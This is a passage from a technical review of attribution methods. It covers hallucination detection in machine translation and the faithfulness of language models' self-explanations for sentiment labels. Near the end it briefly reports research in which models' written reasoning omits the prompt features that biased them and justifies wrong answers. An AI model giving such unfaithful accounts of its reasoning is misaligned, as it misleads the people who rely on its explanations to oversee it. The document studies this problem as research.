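$$\text{source share} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad \text{log-probability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Other competing methods used separate models. LaBSE turns the source and the translation into vectors and measures their similarity, XNLI estimates whether each sentence implies the other, and COMET-QE predicts translation quality.

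The data were 3,415 German-to-English translations that earlier detection methods had picked out as suspicious from a set of 1.8 million. Annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. In the table, AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random non-hallucination, so random guessing scores 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector flags enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

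| Detector | AUROC, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |

For hallucinations with no support in the source, the source share had more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE. For all hallucinations together, it was slightly less precise than log-probability. At its precision of 12.5%, catching 90% of the 323 hallucinations means flagging about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, compared with about 1,100 for LaBSE.

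Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging causes the difference. Suppose half the tokens in a translation are invented and have a source share of 0.3, while the others have a normal share of 0.7. The average is 0.5, which may not look unusual.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, took 380 hallucinations from the dataset and found that 104 of them were the same sentence about the friendly staff. The results therefore depend partly on how well each detector handles this one recurring failure.

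Dale and colleagues also used the source share to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly disabling parts of the network, and kept the one with the highest source share. Annotators judged the results for 200 sentences. The percentage of correct translations rose from 20% to 49%, compared with 54% using COMET-QE to select the alternative and 56% using LaBSE. All three methods cut hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The annotators did not judge randomly chosen alternatives, so some of the improvement may come simply from translating again.

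### Other languages and other faults

The source share's advantage over log-probability did not hold up across languages. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators marked hallucinations and omissions in translations by NLLB-200, a multilingual model, in 18 translation directions. The dataset has 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024). On average, log-probability detected hallucinated sentences more reliably than the source share did. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had done well on German to English, was close to chance.

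The source share sometimes separates a faulty translation from a correct one when log-probability doesn't, but not always. NLLB-200 correctly copied the name "Kemet" into Spanish with an average log-probability of −2.76, yet it scored higher, at −2.40, when it turned a timestamp into a sentence about a social security bill. The source share ranked the two correctly, at 0.69 for the name and 0.23 for the timestamp. But when the model translated "Bye," as *Hasta luego, amigo*, adding the word "friend", the source share was 0.58, the same as for a correct translation of "Jeez".

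Separate models did poorly on languages with little training data, such as Kashmiri and Yoruba, where XNLI fell close to chance. The translation model's own signals were more useful for these languages, which is a good argument for attribution. The exception among the separate models was BLASER 2.0-QE, which predicts how similar two sentences are in meaning. It matched the best detectors on widely used languages and beat them on the others. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it to collect hallucinations and train a language model further on them.

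Attribution did better on two other tasks in the HalOmi study. To find omissions, Dale and colleagues reversed the calculation and measured how much each source token contributed to the translation. A low average suggests that the model left something out, and this measure was the best detector of omissions. Token contributions were also better than log-probability at identifying which words were hallucinated or omitted, and combining the two worked better still.

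In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) combined whole-sentence detectors by taking a weighted average of their rescaled scores. The table gives AUROC for the German–English data and for ten HalOmi directions, each between English and a widely used language.

| Detector | German–English | HalOmi |
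|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.4 | 86.7 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.2 | 82.3 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 88.8 |
| All available detectors | 94.1 | 91.2 |

The combination had the best AUROC on both datasets, but a user who wants to catch 90% of hallucinations may gain little over using log-probability alone. At that level on HalOmi, the combination would wrongly flag 28.85% of the other translations, compared with 28.86% for log-probability alone and 58.40% for the source share alone.

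### The pattern of credit within the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, question whether hallucinations have a low source share. They misspelled words, capitalised words or inserted a token in English sentences, and kept the cases where the Chinese translation changed almost completely. Using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), they found that these hallucinations had a slightly higher source share (by about 0.1) than the original translations. This contradicts the result for unrelated prefixes. It also seems at odds with ALTI+'s success on fully detached hallucinations, although the attribution methods, languages and ways of obtaining hallucinations all differed.

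Hallucinations did differ in how the credit moved. The same source tokens kept getting it, whereas in a normal translation different tokens get credit at different steps. Xu and colleagues measured this as the cosine similarity between the source scores of neighbouring stretches of output, where 1 means no change in the distribution.

They then trained a small classifier, with fewer than 400 parameters, on this similarity and the scores of the first and last source tokens. The training examples came from altered sentences, but they tested the classifier on natural translations of European Union law (German to English) and TED talks (English to Chinese).

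| Detector | AUROC, German–English | AUROC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| LASER (sentence similarity) | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| XLM-R, trained to spot hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Classifier using attention | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| Classifier using LRP | 91.4 | 96.5 |

This is the best evidence that attribution can improve a detector. The classifier with LRP scores had the highest AUROC in both directions, and the same design with attention weights did much worse. Model probability also did much worse. Xu and colleagues noticed that it can be low for a faithful translation with rare words and high for a hallucination made of common ones. However, the comparison did not include LaBSE, which was far better than LASER in Dale and colleagues' German–English test.

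Hallucinations were common in these test sets, at 27% and 45% of the translations. In a more realistic check on 10,000 news sentences, 45% of the 20 translations that the LRP classifier ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations. Counting only translations that both LRP and LASER flagged raised precision to 89%, but there were only nine of these.

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, looked at how widely the credit is spread at each step. They applied integrated gradients to a Romanian-to-English model that had learned from noisy data. It translated a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical as a reference to an article of a European directive. Their measure was entropy, which is low when a few tokens have most of the credit and high when the credit is spread evenly:

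$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of source token $i$. Entropy averaged 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

At first sight, this conflicts with Xu and colleagues' finding that hallucinations rely on a small part of the source. But Xu and colleagues averaged each token's credit over the whole translation before measuring concentration, so both findings can be true. An invented example with two source tokens and two output tokens shows how:

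| | Credit at step 1 | Credit at step 2 | Average credit | Entropy per step | Similarity of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Hallucination | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 | 1 |

The hallucination has more evenly spread credit at each step, but more concentrated credit overall because the favoured token never changes.

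Tang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether each token was hallucinated, using the entropy of the source and prefix scores, along with related features. It reached an F1 score of 0.61. The labels were crude, because every token in a translation counted as hallucinated if people had rated the whole translation below 25 out of 100. Tang and colleagues did not compare the classifier with log-probability. Checking for source tokens missing from the model's vocabulary is even simpler and might also have worked, since sentences with such tokens tended to get the worst translations.

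They then tried to reduce hallucinations by continuing to train the model with a penalty on high source entropy. Integrated gradients would have been too slow for this, so they approximated them with a single step. To evaluate the result without reference translations, they used Google Translate to translate the English back into Romanian and measured BLEU against the original.

| Further training | All sentences | Previously hallucinated | Previously correct |
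|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.90 | 10.71 | 35.29 |
| With entropy penalty | 38.25 | 24.46 | 44.90 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces hallucinations. The previously hallucinated sentences gained nearly 14 points, which supports this, but the correctly translated ones also gained almost 10, so much of the effect was not specific to hallucinations. Nobody counted the hallucinations that remained. Romanian may also be an easy case. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that nearly all the Romanian–English hallucinations in its data were fully detached, and that most detectors find that kind easily.

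### Additions by language models

Zaranis and colleagues tested prompted language models and found that a low source share was a good sign of fully detached hallucinations in Tower, with an AUROC of 97.3 for German to English and 88.7 for English to Russian. In Llama-2, it was barely better than chance (52.3). Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example in the prompt, which explains why the source got so little credit.

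Other additions are much smaller. In one of Vasileva and Sim's examples, an English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation adds a mention of North Korea. This would hardly change the average source share. If one token in 20 has a share of 0.2 instead of 0.7, the average falls by 0.025.

Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, checked a translation model's output without having its attention weights. They instead used a word-alignment program and flagged any two or more consecutive target words without a link to the source. On 197 English-to-Italian translations from 2023, this found 17 of 22 small additions but raised 59 false alarms. A quality-estimation model they had trained on artificial additions raised no false alarms but found only 18% of the additions.

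Some of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages, such as "get" becoming the three words *avranno a disposizione*. Others came from translators helpfully spelling something out. Newer language models do this too, for example by expanding "DOJ" to the Italian for "Department of Justice". Even a perfect measure of source influence would not fully solve this problem, because a detector also has to distinguish justified additions from unjustified ones.

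### Wrong gender

A translation with the wrong gender can be correct in every other way, so its average source share is unlikely to reveal the error. The score of the source pronoun may not reveal it either. In Sarti and colleagues' Dutch example from *Inseq*, the model wrongly translated "her" as *zijn* ("his"), yet "her" had the largest score in the row for *zijn*. The pronoun may have led the model to produce a possessive without determining which one.

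Attanasio and colleagues reported a different pattern in 2023. When the prompted models they studied gave a person the wrong gender, the models tended to make little use of the source pronoun that indicated the correct one. They then tried to fix this by putting example translations in the prompt. Attribution helped to suggest a cause here, which is a more promising use than detection, because a program can detect the error by comparing the gender of the source pronoun with that of the translated word.

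A suggested cause still needs a test. For the Dutch sentence, one could change "her" to "his" and see whether the probability of *zijn* rises. If it hardly changes, the model made little use of the pronoun's gender. The other possible cause is the masculine noun *leraar*, which one could test by changing it to the feminine *lerares* in the target prefix.

### Explaining the judge

Another way to find wrong words is to explain a model that scores the quality of whole translations. Attribution divides responsibility for the score among the translation's words, so a mistranslated word that lowered the score should stand out. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this idea in the 2021 Eval4NLP shared task and a 2022 study, using models given only the source and the translation.

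Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *The Inside Story*, extended it to judges that also read a human reference translation. COMET encodes the source, translation and reference separately and then combines the results, while UniTE encodes them together. The researchers compared the attributions with errors that experts had marked in translations of news and TED talks, for English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. They tried four ways of scoring each word of the translation:

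- Embedding similarity: the highest cosine similarity between the word's representation and any word of the reference or source. A low value suggests an error.
- Gradient: the L2 norm of the gradient for the word's embedding.
- Attention: the attention weights, combined over the five best heads.
- Attention times gradient: each head's attention weights multiplied by the norm of the gradient for its value vectors.

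The table gives averages over the three language pairs. AUC works like AUROC but runs from 0 to 1, and recall is the share of marked error words that appear among the top-scored words. The similarity scores for COMET use only the reference, the setting that worked best.

| Scores | COMET, AUC | COMET, recall | UniTE, AUC | UniTE, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.679 | 0.352 | 0.646 | 0.309 |
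| Gradient | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.606 | 0.257 |
| Attention | 0.608 | 0.268 | 0.659 | 0.342 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.669 | 0.295 | 0.693 | 0.351 |

For COMET, embedding similarity, the simplest signal, worked best on average. It doesn't trace how COMET reached its score, so we can learn little from its success about the value of attribution. For UniTE, attention times gradient worked better. Rei and colleagues think the difference comes from the models' designs, since attention can link the translation to the reference only when a model encodes them together. Even the best scores found only about 35% of the marked words, which is too few for an editor to rely on.

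Most of these errors were minor, so Rei and colleagues inserted serious ones into correct Chinese-to-English translations: wrong negations, names and numbers, and invented additions. These were easier to find using the attributions, especially the additions. COMET's scores often missed the wrong negations, names and numbers, and other researchers had already found that COMET penalises such errors too lightly. If an error doesn't affect a metric's score, a faithful explanation of that score won't highlight it, so poor recall can reveal a fault in the metric.

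All these scores explain the judge, not the translation model. Someone who only wants to find wrong words may not need them, because a model can learn to predict error spans directly from expert-marked examples.

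## What changes when a prompted language model judges sentiment?

People can ask a chatbot whether a film review is positive and which words mattered. The list of words looks like an attribution and takes only a few more lines of text, but it is a new prediction with its own inputs, and the model may generate it without drawing on the computation behind the label. A model trained on many discussions of films could list "superb" and "moving" because people usually name such words. These lists therefore need the same tests of faithfulness as computed scores.

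### Asking for word scores

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to label 100 film-review sentences from SST and to give every word a score from −1 to 1. They requested the scores before the label in one prompt and after it in another. They couldn't see ChatGPT's probabilities, so in both prompts they also requested a confidence between 0 and 1. They used this number as the model's output to compute leave-one-out and LIME scores for comparison.

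| Order | Scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, then label | Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Scores, then label | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Scores, then label | Self-reported | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Label, then scores | Leave-one-out | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Label, then scores | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Label, then scores | Self-reported | 0.27 | 0.22 |

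The self-reported scores did about as well as LIME, which needed an average of 183 altered copies and about 20 minutes per sentence. Yet the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, and the test may be too coarse to distinguish good scores from bad ones. ChatGPT gave round confidence values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which often stayed the same when a word was removed. When it gave the scores first, removing a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. In one example, ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.9 for a sentence that praised a film as one of the greatest fantasy-adventure movies ever. After the researchers removed "greatest" and several other words, leaving little more than "One of the movies", the confidence was still 0.8.

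The meaning of the self-reported scores is also unclear. The prompts define −1 as negative and 1 as positive sentiment, so the model could be rating each word's usual meaning. When the model gives the scores before the label, there isn't yet a label to explain. Including sample scores in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because ChatGPT tended to copy them. In one case, "great" had a score of 0.825 in an example, and ChatGPT gave it 0.825 again in a new sentence.

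Asking the model for scores may even change its label. Accuracy was 92% when the model gave only a label and a confidence, 88% when it also gave scores afterwards, and 85% when it gave the scores first. These gaps are a few sentences out of 100, but Huang and colleagues point out that a different prompt effectively makes a different model. An explanation produced with one prompt may therefore not apply to a label produced with another.

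### Removing the words a model lists

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided written confidences. For IMDB reviews, their test works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the review's sentiment.
2. Ask for the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. Replace those words in the review with a marker for redacted text.
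4. Ask for the sentiment again in a new conversation, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review. The test uses a new conversation because a model that can still see the earlier request might change its answer to fit that request.

Results depended on the model and on the form of the explanation. Mistral 7B was by far the best at listing words for reviews. Llama 2 70B did poorly on reviews, but its lists passed consistently on a simple question-answering task and on a test of inference between sentences. Falcon 40B did best when the models had to redact the words instead of listing them. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general. They add that a failure shows only that a particular prompt didn't produce a faithful explanation, not that the model can't give one.

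A pass doesn't show that the model can inspect its own workings either. A model will pass without this ability if it classifies reviews by the words people would use and also lists the words people would list. Llama 2 70B's pass rate changed little when the prompt asked what a human would need to determine the sentiment instead of what "you" would need.

The test can also be too easy when there is no limit on how much text the model can change. Another version called for the smallest edit that would reverse the sentiment. Given a review that called a film about Ned Kelly "awful", Llama 2 70B rewrote nearly the whole text as praise. The new label was positive, so the explanation passed, but it reveals very little about which words in the original mattered.

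Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, restricted the explanation to one word. They used Tulu 2, a family of models based on Llama 2, and the Sentiment140 collection of tweets. They also used leave-one-out to find each tweet's most influential word, and trained the models to name it. The table shows how often redacting the chosen word changed the label.

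| Word redacted | Tulu 2 7B | Tulu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice, before training | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Model's choice, after training | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| Highest leave-one-out score | 34.2% | 30.4% |

The comparison is approximate because the last row uses 1,000 of the training tweets and the other rows use separate test tweets. When a model chooses between two labels, removing the word with the highest leave-one-out score changes the label whenever removing any other single word would. For about two thirds of the tweets, even a perfect report would therefore have failed the test, which helps explain the low rates.

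Training on the correct labels alone barely changed the rates, so the gain came from the explanations. Training to list words also made the models better at redacting or replacing them, which Doi and colleagues take as a sign of a broader improvement. A more cautious reading is that the models learned to predict leave-one-out results. This would be useful because one short answer could replace many runs. But the answers would also inherit leave-one-out's weaknesses, including its failure to credit words that duplicate each other.

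### Comparing reports with outside evidence

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared the words that models highlight to explain their own classifications with words that people had marked. A later version of the paper covers Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. One of its datasets has 263 SST sentences marked by Jakobsen and colleagues' annotators. Another has 250 sentences in English, Danish and Italian, marked by two native speakers of each language.

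They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which the person and the model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each marks 6 of 20 tokens and they have 4 in common. They agree on those 4 and on the 12 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, which gives a kappa of about 0.52.

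Most of the values for sentiment were between 0.4 and 0.6, but Mistral in Danish and Italian and Gemma in Danish were just over 0.3. These values are all much better than the near-chance agreement between people's marks and the relevance-propagation scores that Jakobsen and colleagues computed for older models. But we would expect models trained on human writing to agree with people whether or not their lists are faithful. The models had probably also seen the English SST sentences in training.

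Brandl and Eberle tested faithfulness separately by changing input tokens. They conclude that self-reports pick out words that matter for the prediction, while relevance propagation and gradient times input tend to emphasise structural and formatting tokens. They asked for highlights only when the model's label was correct, and Madsen and colleagues also discarded cases the model got wrong. However, those cases were the most informative in Nguyen's test with crowdworkers.

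Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, did include reviews that the model labelled wrongly. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 IMDB reviews, 96.5% of them correctly, and explained each label in free text. Patil then trained two kinds of linear classifier, in which a word's contribution is its weight in the review times a learned coefficient. For each review, he took the five words that most supported the classifier's label and the five that most opposed it, and counted how many appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

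| Linear classifier | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Opposing words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Right | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Logistic regression | Wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| Support vector machine | Right | 28.2% | 11.2% |
| Support vector machine | Wrong | 18.8% | 20.5% |

Patil suggests that explanations of wrong labels draw on misleading words in the text. A simpler possibility is that the explanations only justify the label. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly calls a review positive while the linear classifier calls it negative, the words of praise count as "opposing". An explanation written only to justify the positive label would mention those words, whatever had caused the mistake. Patil states that the comparison measures overlap with outside evidence, not faithfulness.

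The strongest model in any of these experiments is DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, so the experiments don't show whether explanations from the leading models of 2026 are more faithful.

### Computing scores for a prompted model

One can still compute scores for the input words instead of asking the model to explain itself, but with prompting the input also contains instructions, formatting and perhaps some labelled examples, and the output is an ordinary next token such as "positive". A score for that token's logit partly explains why the model wrote a label at all. An instruction such as "Answer in one word" may raise the logits for both "positive" and "negative", and so get a higher score than "superb". Scoring the difference between the two logits removes this shared effect, as Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores do.

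The shared effect may partly explain why relevance propagation emphasised formatting tokens. Such scores could be faithful and still leave a reader's question about the review unanswered. Another option is to keep the instructions fixed and score only the review, but the scores then hold only for that prompt.

Removal methods become expensive because each altered text needs a run of a model with billions of parameters. ContextCite, a 2024 method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences of a text supplied in the prompt. Like LIME, it removes random sets of sentences, measures how probable the original output remains, and fits a linear function:

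$$\log \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, $p(v)$ is the probability of the original output, and the coefficient $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left side converts the probability into a number that can take any value, which suits a sum better because a sum can also take any value. The coefficients must be fitted again for each new text.

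AT2, the later method that weights attention heads by their usefulness, learns those weights once from removals and then reuses them. In their 2025 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which took about 64,000 runs. Fitting 2,000 texts separately with 32 runs each would take the same number, so AT2 saves computation only for someone who wants to explain many outputs of the same model.

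| Method | Access needed | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported list | Text output | Part of an answer |
| Leave-one-out | Output probabilities | One run per word |
| Linear fit over removals | Output probabilities | 32 to 256 runs in the AT2 comparison |
| Gradient norm | Model weights | At least one backward pass |
| AT2 | Model weights | Less than half a run, after training |

One measure of accuracy was the fall in the output's log-probability after removing the five top-scored parts. The other was the rank correlation, over many random removals, between the summed scores of the remaining parts and the output's actual probability. On both measures, AT2 beat gradient norms and average attention, and did about as well as linear fits that used many removals. It worked nearly as well after training on general instructions as after training on the task itself.

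All of this evidence comes from question answering and news summarisation, with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Sentiment may be harder for AT2 because, like attention rollout, it would give the same scores whether a one-word label was "positive" or "negative".

Using a substitute model that takes less computation can also make an explanation less faithful to what the language model computed. Xiao and colleagues avoid running the language model repeatedly by calculating exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts each output token from similar passages in the supplied text. These values are only as faithful to the language model as the classifier is. Xiao and colleagues' tests, too, mainly concern question answering.

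If a commercial service doesn't provide weights or probabilities, a user can request the label many times and estimate its probability by counting the answers. But if removing a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.999 to 0.98, the change usually won't show up in 20 attempts. It is easier to have the model write its confidence as a number, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that these numbers are too coarse for scoring single words.

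### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write out reasoning before they give a label. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the label, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

A word in the review can affect the label directly or by changing the reasoning the model writes first. For example, given the review "The acting is superb", a model writes "The reviewer praises the acting" and then "positive". The table gives invented values for the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative".

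| Review | Reasoning | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Original | 4 |
| Without "superb" | Original | 3.5 |
| Without "superb" | Written afresh | 0 |

Removing "superb" has an effect of only 0.5 if the original reasoning is kept, because that reasoning already contains the praise. The effect is 4 if the model writes new reasoning without the word. Crediting only the input words for the final label, with the reasoning fixed, would therefore miss most of the effect. Similarly, in translation, a target prefix can make up for a missing source word. Generating new reasoning captures the whole effect, but the results vary between attempts, and ten attempts for each word of a 20-word review would take 200 complete answers.

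Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead score the reasoning itself. They divide it into sentences or tokens and measure how much each of these, and any text in the prompt, contributes to the final response. In tests on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, AT2 again beat gradient norms and average attention. The tasks were questions about passages of text and about opinions on global issues, not sentiment analysis.

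For a sentiment label, such scores could be accurate but uninformative. If the model's reasoning ends with "So the review is positive", that sentence may get nearly all the credit. The analyst then has to work out how much the earlier sentences contributed to that one, and how much the words of the review contributed to those sentences. Multiplying the scores along this chain assumes that influence passes on proportionally, as attention rollout assumes between layers.

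A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, so reading it is not a reliable way to explain the answer. Patil cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning omitted biasing features of the prompt and justified wrong answers. Lanham and colleagues use another test, in which they insert an error such as "2 + 3 = 6" into the reasoning and check whether the answer follows it. Madsen and colleagues object that a model might treat the error as a typo and ignore it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning. To test whether a word in a review, such as an actor's name, influenced the answer, one can instead remove it and have the model reason afresh several times. This measures the word's effect even if the reasoning never mentions it.
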